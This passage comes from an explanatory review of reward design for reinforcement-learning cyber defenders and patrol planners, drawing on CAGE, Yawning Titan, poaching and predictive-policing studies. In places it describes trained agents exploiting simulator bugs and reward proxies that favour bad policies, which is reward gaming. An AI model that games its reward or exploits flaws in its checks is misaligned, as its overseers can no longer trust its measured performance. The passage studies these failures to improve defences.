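Probably no individual agent lost close to the average of 18 machines. If the failed runs lost about 32 machines, as the dense-reward agents did, then roughly eleven of the 25 combined-reward runs must have come close to 0.94, along with about four of the clean-network runs. Training 25 agents and keeping the best would therefore produce a good defender with either reward, but training only one would more likely than not produce a bad one.

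Agents can still perform well in random order. On ten machines, the clean-network agents averaged 0.99 compromised machines, while those trained with the per-machine penalty averaged 6.33. The choice of algorithm also matters. Bates and colleagues repeated the experiments with DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action and picks the highest. Across all sizes in random order, agents trained with the combined reward averaged 1.23 compromised machines with DQN and 4.50 with PPO.

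### Why some rewards taught so little

The total-loss reward did worst almost everywhere. On a line of 50 machines, the attacker needs 50 successful attacks to capture them all, which takes about 56 steps with no defence. Even an unskilled defender can delay that beyond step 100. Once that happens, every action earns the same zero reward, so the advantages vanish and training has nothing to reinforce. Bates and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as the defender improves, because there are fewer total losses to learn from.

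The reward is also misspecified in the sense defined earlier, because a defender that loses 49 of 50 machines earns as much as one that loses none. When decoys were available and the attacker moved first, the total-loss agents earned an average reward of 0.0, the highest possible, even though the attacker compromised an average of 9.3 machines.

The per-machine penalty's failure is more surprising, because that reward nearly matches the ground truth score. When the attacker moves first, a defender that restores each machine at once ends every step with a clean network. It gets both the maximum reward of zero and the best ground truth score, so the loss due to the reward, L, is zero. The complex reward favours the same behaviour, because it deducts 0.5 points for a restore and at least 1 for a machine left compromised. Yet on ten machines with decoys, only 7 of the 25 per-machine runs and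 5 of the 25 complex runs found the best policy. On 50 machines, none of them did, while all 25 runs with each of the two best sparse rewards succeeded.

Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards bias agents towards inferior solutions. In this setting, PPO did not reach the right solution even though the dense rewards favoured it. This failure is a good reason to prefer the sparse rewards in practice, but it is evidence about learning, and a better training method could fix it.

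They tested whether the reward's positive sign was responsible by subtracting 1 from the clean-network reward, so that it gives 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. The results on ten machines were much the same. Changing the per-machine penalty to a bonus for each clean machine still gave poor results.

Larger shifts initially ruined the training because the standard PPO code sets one shared limit on the size of each update to the policy and the critic. A critic that has to predict large numbers makes large errors, which use up most of that limit and leave the policy almost unchanged. Most of the damage disappeared when Bates and colleagues gave the two networks separate limits and tuned the settings further. The per-machine penalty on 50 machines can be fifty times as large as the clean-network reward on a single step, so it may well cause the same problem. Dividing the penalty by the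 number of machines would be a simple way to check.

### Where the dense rewards won

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards that match the goal and that the agent encounters often during training. A defender that moves first and has no decoys rarely encounters the reward for a clean network. The attacker moves last in each step, so the network can end the step clean only if the attacker does nothing, which happens one time in ten. Even a perfect defender therefore collects only about 10 points in an episode.

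*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), a smaller forerunner of the 2026 paper, found that the per-machine penalty beat the clean-network reward on every network of ten machines or more. With 50 machines, agents trained with the penalty lost 8.30 machines on average, while those trained with the clean-network reward lost 12.68. Agents trained with the combined reward, which the 2026 paper added, lost 14.31.

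The DQN results include another exception. With decoys available and the defender moving first, agents trained with the per-machine penalty averaged 0.77 compromised machines, compared with 1.25 for the combined reward and 2.12 for the clean-network reward. According to the 2026 paper's discussion, the two sparse rewards perform best regardless of the attacker's timing or whether decoys are available. The results in its appendices support this claim in most of the settings tested, but not all.

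### A closer contest in MiniCAGE

The advantage of the sparse rewards shrinks in MiniCAGE, which has subnets, firewalls and machines of different importance. The table compares the clean-network reward with the standard CAGE 2 penalties for PPO agents facing B-line. Counts are averages per 100-step episode.

| Measure | Clean network | CAGE 2 penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines (ground truth score) | 1.29 | 1.41 |
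| Ground truth score, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access, operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access, enterprise machines | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access, user machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Restores | 66.3 | 85.6 |

The averages differ only slightly, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51) just overlap. In the worst cases the order reverses, with DQN as well. The claim that sparse rewards produce less risky defenders does not hold in the more realistic of the two simulators, at least by the paper's own measure of risk.

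Agents trained on the clean-network reward keep the attacker among the user machines, but when that fails they are more likely to lose the factory than agents trained on the CAGE 2 penalties, which give up much of the enterprise subnet and protect the operational server at the last moment. Bates and colleagues consider it untenable in real life to keep an intruder so close to the target. A company with customer records on its enterprise servers would surely agree, but a plant operator might not if one stoppage would ruin a week's production.

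Per episode, the CAGE 2 agents allow about 28 more privileged accesses to enterprise machines and the operational server than the clean-network agents, which cause 0.25 more disruptions. If each of these accesses is equally harmful and user machines are ignored, a rough calculation suggests that the clean-network agents are better unless one disruption is as bad as about 113 accesses.

This treats every disruption as equally long, which may make the clean-network agents look better than they are. According to the guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus* repository, the CAGE 2 penalty for disruption continues until the defender restores the operational server. The clean-network agents restored it 0.38 times per episode, compared with 11.91 for the others. Under the CAGE 2 penalties, the clean-network agents lose a median of 0.97 points per step but a mean of 1.37, which is consistent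 with a few episodes going very badly.

The combined reward performed best in Yawning Titan but looks worse here. Agents trained with it averaged 1.35 compromised machines but allowed 2.56 disruptions per episode, even though the reward explicitly penalises disruptions. That many disruptions would rule it out for a defender mainly concerned with production.

Bates and colleagues also note that the sparse-reward agents restore machines less often, even though they aren't penalized for restoring. This is true in MiniCAGE, but the agents still make 66 restores in 100 steps, about 63 of them on user machines. On a real network, somebody's computer would be reset to a clean state on nearly two of every three steps, and none of these rewards accounts for the effect on the person using it.

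The 2026 experiment's CAGE 2 agents may also have been a weak comparison. Under the penalties they trained on, they lost 0.99 points per step, or about 99 per episode, and most of that must have come from restores. The retrained competition winner that Bates and colleagues used in 2023 lost 16.0 points per episode against the same attacker and under the same penalties. That agent had a special rule for choosing decoys and trained for 75,000 episodes instead of 25,000, and the two simulators differ somewhat. Still, a sixfold gap suggests that the CAGE 2 agents had not learned the policy that scores best under the CAGE 2 penalties. The experiment therefore shows how the two rewards compare under default settings and modest training, but it can't establish which of them describes the better defence.

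### How far the recommendation reaches

In their lay summary for the machine learning conference ICML, Bates and colleagues describe the clean-network reward as consistently more effective, less risky and far more reproducible, with an advantage that grows as the environment becomes larger and more realistic. The advantage does grow with size in most of the Yawning Titan results, but the MiniCAGE results suggest the opposite about realism, risk and reproducibility. On the paper's measure of variation between training runs, where lower is more consistent, the clean-network reward scored 0.46 in MiniCAGE and the CAGE 2 penalties scored 0.31.

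Bates and colleagues are more careful in the paper's limitations section, where they write that sparse rewards work well partly because each episode starts with an uncompromised network, or close to one. They do not claim that such rewards are better everywhere. An agent that begins with a clean network earns points immediately and only has to learn how to keep earning them. If an intruder already held ten machines, as can happen when defenders are called in after a breach, the agent would earn nothing until it had cleaned all ten faster than the intruder could spread, and an untrained agent might never manage that by accident.

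They also acknowledge that the ground truth score needs information that only a simulator has. The score can therefore help with choosing a reward or an agent before deployment, but it cannot be used to monitor the agent afterwards.

Hicks and colleagues give the same advice with a similar condition. They recommend sparse rewards for tasks that start from an uncompromised network, and suggest training on small networks before larger ones if the agent rarely finds a reward. Their advice is informed, but it does not independently confirm the experiments because the group includes two of the 2026 paper's three authors.

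### Rewards written by a language model

Sparse rewards reduce the number of values a designer has to choose. Another approach is to keep the elaborate reward and have a language model propose the values. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tried this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*. They gave the model a description of the Cyberwheel simulator and a reward file based on expert advice. Then they asked it to rewrite the file for a more proactive defender, or for a more aggressive or more stealthy attacker.

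The network had 15 hosts in three subnets. The defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The expert file deducted 20 points for placing a decoy and had no penalty for doing nothing. Claude's first proactive version gave 20 points for each decoy, plus 2 on every later step, and penalized doing nothing. After a further request, Claude wrote a second version that deducted 5 points for a decoy and half a point on later steps, still less than its penalty for doing nothing.

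The attacker's style also determined how many points the defender lost when the attacker struck a genuine machine. For a final, damaging attack, the expert file set the penalty at 50 points. The aggressive version set it at 150 immediately and the stealthy version at 15, both with a further 50 on each later step.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a defender on each of the nine pairings of three defender files and three attacker files, then tested it for 50 episodes of 100 steps. They measured how many steps the attacker took to do its first damage, which, like the ground truth score, doesn't depend on the reward. In 95 per cent of episodes, the attacker needed more steps than the number given in the table, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

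| Attacker file | Expert defender file | First proactive file | Second proactive file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should use the policy trained with the expert reward against an ordinary attacker and switch to the one trained with the second proactive reward against a stealthy or aggressive attacker. Their experiment can't support that conclusion because the attacker followed the same script in all nine cases and, as they explain, only the reward changed. Their "stealthy" attacker is an ordinary attacker whose actions deduct a different number of points from the defender's score. The results are better read as a comparison of nine rewards against one opponent, in which the second proactive reward with the stealthy point values did best.

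Even that ranking is fragile, because each figure depends on only 5 per cent of 50 episodes, or two or three bad cases. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, and Rice and colleagues found when they retrained KEEP that the same reward can give very different agents from different seeds.

The first proactive file shows how a plausible request can produce a bad proxy. The language model was asked for a more proactive defender, and it wrote a reward for activity. By the paper's formula, a decoy placed on the first step earns more than 200 points by the end of a 100-step episode, enough to offset four damaging attacks at the expert file's rate. The resulting agents placed many decoys, and in every row of the table at least one alternative did as well or better. A language model can write reward values quickly, but a person still has to check how they add up over an episode.

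### Faults in the simulator and what they teach

All these comparisons assume that the simulator works as its designers intended. In 2023, Bates and colleagues measured the effect of two errors in the CAGE 2 simulator. In the competition version, one exploit always failed on two of the user machines, and the defender's first observation wrongly indicated that the attacker had scanned every host. When Bates and colleagues retrained the winning agent after the organisers had fixed both errors, its loss against B-line rose from 13.8 to 16.0 points per 100-step episode. Retraining it on the old version reproduced the old score, so the change in the simulator caused the increase.

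That does not prove that the winner exploited the errors, because any defender would have scored better against an attacker whose exploits fail. But an agent trained on the old version could learn to guard those two machines less well, which would have been the right choice in that version. In 2023 Bates and colleagues suspected that bugs in the first CAGE challenge had allowed some unorthodox strategies of this kind.

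Emerson and colleagues later found more faults, including a type of decoy that the defender could never take down again. The Alan Turing Institute's guide details another, in which the "remove" action always reported success, whether or not it had cleared the attacker. An agent that relied on those reports would leave intruders in place, while one that learned to distrust them would use "restore" instead, which carries a larger penalty and interrupts someone's work. An observer might then blame the reward for a habit caused by the false reports.

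Some regularities in CAGE 2 could mislead an agent as badly as an error would. The defender detects most exploits 95 per cent of the time, but it always detects the only exploit that works on the operational server. A trained agent can therefore learn to assume that the server is safe if it has detected no exploit there, an assumption that operators of real servers should not make.

The simulator also has fixed rules for moves that conflict on the same step. Restoring a machine overrides an attacker's attempt to escalate to root access there, but fails if the attacker is exploiting the machine on that step. B-line's moves follow a predictable sequence, so an agent could learn to delay its restore by one step. This timing would be useless against a real intruder, who does not take turns on a shared clock.

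MiniCAGE, the repaired version, has passed one test of equivalence with CybORG. Emerson and colleagues ran three simple defenders against both scripted attackers in each program, for 500 episodes per pairing, and the total rewards matched almost perfectly. One defender did nothing, and the other two responded to intrusions with restores or decoys. These results rule out large differences between the programs. But a trained agent tries millions of action sequences that no simple rule would produce, and the test could have missed a difference that appears only in one of those.

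## How threats change and why a reward may stop fitting

The scripted attacker B-line behaves the same way throughout training, so a defender trained against it never meets an attacker who has changed. Real attackers buy new tools, notice where the defence is strong and go elsewhere. The networks and parks they attack change as well.

These changes are easier to tell apart if the transition probability P is split into the attacker's behaviour and everything else:

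P(s′ | s, a) = Σ ρ(b | s) × M(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b is an action open to the attacker, and the sum runs over all such actions. The attacker chooses b according to the rule ρ. M describes how machines, users and chance turn both sides' actions into the next state.

*Drift* alters M or ρ for reasons unrelated to the defence. For example, a company might move its files to a cloud service, or poachers might follow antelope to another river in a dry season. P would have changed in the same way if the defender had done nothing.

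A *new capability* gives the attacker more actions or makes its existing ones succeed more often. In Yawning Titan's formula, raising the attacker's skill from 0.5 to 0.8 increases its chance of breaking into a machine of vulnerability 0.5 from 25 to 49 per cent.

A *reaction* makes ρ depend on the defence. If poachers respond by habit to where rangers went last month, designers can add last month's patrols to the state. P is then fixed again, and the agent can learn the habit. The problem is much worse if attackers study the policy itself and choose the best reply to it, because every retrained policy then faces a new P.

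*Deception* changes what the defender observes. An intruder might set off alarms in one subnet before entering another, so an alert that signaled an intrusion during training may now signal a diversion. In a partially observable process, this changes the relationship between states and observations. It can also corrupt the data a defender continues to learn from.

The four overlap. A criminal group that buys a new exploit because its old one stopped working has both reacted and gained a capability.

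### How fast real threats move

Software flaws provide the best-dated evidence, because a public catalogue records when each flaw was published and researchers log the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time between a patch and the first exploitation, which were 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means attacks began, on average, before the patch existed.

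Other counts give very different numbers. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation in the third quarter of 2026, and 71 per cent of exploitation started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from what each company counted. Rapid7 followed 43 serious flaws, while Garrity's company, VulnCheck, included all 495 flaws, however old, that it first identified as exploited in those six months.

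The flaws that attackers exploit fastest matter most to an agent that allocates patches. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity found that attackers had exploited 29 per cent of the flaws in the 2025 count on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. The share fell to 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. An agent that learns of flaws from the catalogue cannot prevent those first attacks, whatever its reward. It also has little time once attack code is public. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that, among exploited flaws that had public attack code, attackers struck 91 per cent within 48 hours.

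Defenders are far slower, taking a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Poireault (2026), *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days. At one large agency, only 1 per cent of flaws fell into that group and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. An agent that earned one point for every patch would earn no more for fixing an urgent flaw than for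 fixing one that could wait.

Garrity found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, similar to the earlier figures for 2024 and 2025. The number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent on the previous six months. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent in early 2026, so an agent that had learned the old ratio would now overestimate the danger of a typical new flaw. This drift could reverse, since evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years later.

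Attackers' reactions to defences are harder to date. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that email phishing fell to 6 per cent of intrusions in 2025 as automated controls improved, while telephone phishing rose to 11 per cent. Kutscher concludes that attackers switched. It seems likely that they were reacting to the better controls, although email would also have lost share if telephone phishing had become more profitable.

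### Telling a stale policy from an unfit reward

When a defender starts to fail after the threat has changed, its operators need to know whether to retrain it or rewrite its reward. Based on the definition of the loss L, they can test this by retraining the defender on the same reward in the new environment and measuring its performance on the true objective. If it does as well as the new conditions allow, the old policy was stale; otherwise, the reward no longer fits.

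The earlier formula for a defender's shortfall applies here too. With J₁ as the true objective in the new environment, π₀ as the old policy and π₁ as the policy that earns the most reward there, it becomes

max J₁(π) − J₁(π₀) = [max J₁(π) − J₁(π₁)] + [J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₀)]

The first bracket is L for the new environment, which retraining on the same reward will not remove. The second is the gain from retraining.

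Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group, which does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A defender that acts every five seconds, like the one Du and Kiekintveld trained, would once have had more than 5,760 decisions in that time and would now have four. A policy that had learned to watch a suspicious machine for ten minutes before rebuilding it would now act far too late. But a penalty for each compromised machine would still be a suitable reward, so training against faster attackers should help.

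Kutscher also reports that ransomware groups, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, now systematically attack backups. Suppose a company's reward deducts one point for each encrypted machine, but the company mainly cares about days of lost work. Recovering a machine takes one day with a backup and 20 days without. The defender can guard either the office machines or the backups, but not both.

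| Policy | Machines encrypted | Days lost if attackers ignore backups | Days lost if attackers destroy unguarded backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard office machines | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Guard backups | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Guarding the office machines earns −2 points and guarding the backups earns −6, whichever kind of attacker turns up, so an agent trained on this reward guards the office machines. That was the better policy against the old attackers. Against the new ones, L rises from 0 to 34 days, and retraining on the same reward changes neither the policy nor L.

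The test is hard to run because a new threat may be more dangerous than the old one, which makes the old score the wrong standard, and nobody knows the best achievable score on a real network. Designers can instead train other defenders on different rewards and look for one that beats the retrained defender on the true objective. If it also earns more of the original reward, the retraining failed to find the best-scoring policy. If it earns less, the original reward ranks the two defenders in the wrong order. One retraining run is not enough, because KEEP's scores varied so much between seeds. The comparison also requires a simulator that contains the new attacker and a way to measure the true objective.

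### How poachers respond to patrols

Wildlife rangers have kept some of the best records of how attackers respond to a defence. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) analysed seven years of data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They reconstructed the patrols from 138,000 GPS points, divided the park into squares, and calculated how many kilometres rangers patrolled and how many signs of illegal activity they found in each square each month. Most of these signs were snares, and the rest included cartridges, traditional weapons and encounters with poachers.

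The model gives the probability that rangers detect illegal activity in square i during period t:

logistic(zᵢ + γaᵢ(t) + βaᵢ(t−1)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here zᵢ measures how attractive the square is to poachers, and aᵢ(t) is the patrol effort there. The coefficient γ measures how much more rangers find when they patrol more in the current period. The coefficient β measures the effect of earlier patrols, and a negative β suggests deterrence. One extra unit of past patrolling multiplies the odds of a detection by e^β, the factor shown in the last column of the table.

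| Past patrols over | Later activity over | γ | β | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.074 | −0.165 | −15% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0.685 | −0.077 | −7% |
| 1 year | 1 month | 1.061 | −0.217 | −20% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 0.676 | −0.042 | −4% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2.159 | −0.306 | −26% |

All five values of β are negative and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Xu and colleagues rescaled patrol effort before fitting the model, so a unit of effort does not correspond to a known number of kilometres, and comparisons between rows are rough.

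To find out whether the poachers had given up or moved, they added a term for past patrols in the surrounding squares, with its own coefficient η. It came out positive every time: 0.696 for a block of three squares by three, 0.392 for five by five and 0.518 for seven by seven. In the smallest block, an extra unit of patrolling around a square doubles the odds of a detection inside it in the next period. This is *displacement*. (The paper labels these as one-month results, but the other coefficients nearly match its three-month figures.)

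The evidence for the direction of displacement is better than the evidence for its size. In the three-by-three version β is only −0.098. Read literally, the coefficients imply that patrolling one square would slightly reduce poaching there and sharply increase it in all eight squares around it, so more patrols would mean more poaching. But the two coefficients can be compared only if the total for the neighbours has the same scale as the effort in a single square, and the paper does not make clear whether it does.

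A more basic difficulty is that the data record only detected activity. Rangers who remove snares in March will find fewer in April even if the poachers have changed nothing. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that rangers remove only about 10 per cent of snares, which would keep this effect small, but a 15 per cent fall in the odds is not large either. The displacement result has a similar problem. Rangers who found snares nearby last month may search more carefully this month, and the model accounts for the distance they walk but not how hard they look.

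The paper's planning algorithm, MIRROR, includes the previous period's patrols in the state, so a trained defender can account for the poachers' reaction. Its reward is the amount of wildlife left at the end of the planning period, not the number of snares found.

### Paying for snares found

A park might well prefer to reward the agent for snares found, since rangers can count them at the end of each patrol, while counting animals is slow and expensive. Suppose poachers lay 10 snares in a square after an unpatrolled month and 2 after a patrolled one. A patrol finds half the snares present, and the rest catch animals by the end of the month.

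When rangers patrol every month, poachers lay 2 snares a month, and the rangers find 1 and miss 1. When rangers patrol every second month, each patrol follows an unpatrolled month, and they find 5 of the 10 snares and miss 5. The next month, the poachers lay 2 snares and nobody looks for them. The rangers then find an average of 2.5 snares per month and miss 3.5.

A reward for snares found therefore favours patrolling every second month, although this kills three and a half times as many animals if each missed snare catches one. Patrolling every third month would find only 1.67 a month, so alternate months are the best schedule of this kind by that reward. The poachers' reaction is what makes the difference:

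| Snares laid after a patrolled month | Every month: found / missed | Every second month: found / missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no reaction) | 5 / 5 | 2.5 / 7.5 |
| 6 | 3 / 3 | 2.5 / 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 / 1 | 2.5 / 3.5 |

If poachers ignore patrols, the schedule that finds more snares also misses fewer, and the reward fits. It stops fitting once deterrence brings the number below 5. Suppose the park trained its defender when poachers ignored patrols, and they have since become cautious. The old policy of monthly patrols is still better, but retraining on the same reward would replace it with the worse one, so the second bracket in the test would be negative.

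A change in budget can also make a reward stop fitting, even if the poachers' habits stay the same. With two such squares, no displacement between them, and enough rangers for only one patrol a month, alternating between the squares finds 5 snares a month in total and misses 7, while staying in one square finds 1 and misses 11. Alternating is therefore better under both the reward and the true objective. If the park then hires a second team, the best defence is to patrol both squares every month, which finds 2 snares and misses 2, but the old rota would still earn a higher reward, with one team sitting idle.

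*Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2021) tests LIZARD, an algorithm with a reward much like this one, in simulations based on poaching data from Cambodia. The reward counts the places where a patrol detects an attack. The paper assumes that the chance of detecting an attack in each place depends on that place's features and the current patrol effort, not on earlier patrols. Under that assumption the reward makes sense, because finding more snares generally means leaving fewer. The Ugandan data give a reason to doubt the assumption, but the measured deterrence looks much weaker than in the snare example, so it is unclear how much harm a false assumption would do.

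### When the records follow the patrols

A defender can also be misled when the threat has not changed, because its own patrols determine what it sees. Most research on this concerns predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police departments send officers there. In 2016 Lum and Isaac simulated the use of one such program, PredPol, against drug offences in Oakland, California. In the simulation, officers kept returning to the same neighbourhoods, and the program's predictions moved away from the true crime rates.

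Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the feedback loop with an urn model. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in. The model assumes that the true crime rates stay constant, that the count of recorded crimes is the only information kept, and that residents report nothing. It also assumes that an officer discovers crime at exactly the true rate, which favours the software.

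If the urn holds n_A and n_B balls, and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, then the next new ball belongs to B with probability

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Suppose an officer's visit uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B, so B has 52.4 per cent of the crime. When B has half the balls, the next new ball is B's with probability 52.4 per cent, which matches its share of the crime. That probability rises to 62.3 per cent when B has 60 per cent of the balls, and to 90.8 per cent when B has 90 per cent. It is always slightly above B's current share, so that share tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100 per cent in the long run. If the two crime rates are equal, the share settles at a random level that depends on the initial counts, and not reliably at 50 per cent.

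Whether this counts as failure depends on the objective. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of the police to match its share of the crime. A department that only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would do best by sending the officer to B every day, which would yield 0.11 discoveries a day instead of 0.105. But it then could not tell if crime moved to A.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Of Oakland's two busiest areas for recorded drug crime, the busier one should receive 56.7 per cent of patrols. When the simulated urn uses only discovered crimes, it gives that area 100 per cent. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives about 60 per cent, which removes most of the error. This improvement depends on residents of both areas reporting crime at the true rate, and Ensign and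 colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't.

They correct for this by discarding some of the discoveries. If the officer goes to B on 90 per cent of days, the system discards 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in B and 10 per cent of those discovered in A. The expected number of discoveries kept from each area is then proportional to its true crime rate. In simulations with this correction, both the urn and PredPol settled around the correct shares, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

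Later researchers disagreed about how much of this happens in practice and why. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used data from a randomised trial in Los Angeles and found that the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine how patrols concentrate after long use of an algorithm. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, whose choices could suffer from the same feedback.

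Semsar and colleagues describe two other replies. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and found that using victims' reports does not solve the problem, because the model predicts too few hot spots in districts where people report less crime. Chapman and colleagues blamed the forecasting model's assumptions. But when they removed the feedback from their own simulation with randomly distributed crime, no hot spots formed, which suggests that the feedback was responsible.

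Semsar and colleagues then ran their own 300-day simulation with crime records from Baltimore, using eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. The older practice of sending officers to recent hot spots produced a similar loop. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight combinations, and in five of them it had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and White neighbourhoods. That gap grew fastest under the hot spot method that used one month of data in five of the eight combinations, although PredPol's bias grew faster according to the paper's abstract. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies. So the loop does not seem limited to one program, and which neighbourhoods get the extra patrols depends on the city and its records.

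A network defender can fall into the same loop if it scans mainly where it has found intruders before. LIZARD counteracts this by favouring places with few observations. For each combination of place and level of effort, it adds a margin of √(3 ln t / 2n) to the average result, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times it has tried that combination. After 100 rounds, the margin is 2.6 for a combination tried once and 0.37 for one tried 50 times, on a scale where a detection counts as 1. LIZARD also excludes from n any visits made before it was in use, because rangers tend to go where they expect to find snares.

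Neither method helps on devices the defender cannot monitor. Kutscher reports that espionage groups deliberately target routers and other devices at the edge of a network, which typically lack detection software. Intruders using one piece of malware stayed for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90. A defender that learns from alerts would receive none from those devices, and Ensign and colleagues' correction would have no discoveries to use. A scan that cannot detect the malware would add misleading evidence that the device is safe.

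## Trained defenders facing attackers they have not met

Researchers usually test a trained defender on the attackers it trained against, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new attacker. McFadden and colleagues checked 66 papers for this problem. In 34.9 per cent, the researchers made no allowance for attackers or networks that would change in practice, and in another 19.7 per cent they allowed for only some of the changes. The rest dealt with change adequately or studied a task that did not involve any. The most common mistake was assuming that the opponent always behaves the same way.

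### Swapping one scripted attacker for another

McFadden and colleagues used PPO to train defenders in MiniCAGE against B-line, Meander, or a mixture of the two, then tested each defender against all three. The best possible score is zero, and brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Trained against | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
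| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

Defenders trained on B-line lose 85 more points to Meander than to B-line. Only about half of that gap comes from unfamiliarity. Defenders trained on Meander lose 43 fewer points to it, but they still lose 61, which is 42 more than the B-line defenders lose to B-line. Those 42 points reflect how hard Meander is for this kind of agent.

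Mixed training helps against the attacker that a specialist was not trained against. It cuts the loss to B-line from 79.0 points to 40.2, and the loss to Meander from 104.1 to 79.2, although the intervals for Meander almost touch. McFadden and colleagues also conclude that the mixed defender wins on the mixed test, but with intervals this wide, −60.2 and −61.4 are indistinguishable. Compared with the B-line specialist, the mixed defender loses 25 fewer points against Meander but 21 more against B-line, so the gain nearly cancels out. An operator who cared only about the worst result would also have no reason to prefer it to the Meander specialist, since both lose about 79 points against their harder attacker.

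A better agent may avoid this trade-off. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe KEEP, the defender that Rice and colleagues later retrained. For CAGE 2, they picked B-line or Meander at random for each of 100,000 training episodes, and one version of the agent lost only 14.8 points to B-line and 16.5 to Meander over 100 steps. When they trained it on Meander alone, it did slightly worse against Meander than when they trained it on both.

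McFadden and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only the order of moves within a step changed.

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

A defender trained to move first falls from −17.2 to −72.7 when the attacker moves first, but a defender trained to move second loses only about five points when the order is reversed. This may be because both sides in MiniCAGE choose their actions from the state at the start of the step. If the attacker's action takes effect first, the network has already changed when the defender's action takes effect. Training under those conditions rewards a defender for anticipating the attacker's next move, which does little harm when the defender moves first.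 A defender that always moves first in training can react to what it observes without anticipating the attacker's move.

Even when the test order was random, defenders that had always moved second in training did better than those trained in random order. They lost 18.3 points, compared with 24.6, and the intervals do not overlap. Move order can make a 55-point difference, but it is easy to lose track of because McFadden and colleagues describe the simulator's usual order as defender first in their main text and attacker first in an appendix.

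### Slower and more aggressive versions of a familiar attacker

The problem has been known since the second CAGE competition. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) altered the attacker Meander so that it could waste turns on machines it already held. Three untrained defenders, including one that did nothing, lost 11 to 24 per cent fewer points to this weaker attacker, but five of the six trained defenders lost more. The entry that had come second in the competition lost 26.8 points instead of 19.5, a small increase in absolute terms.

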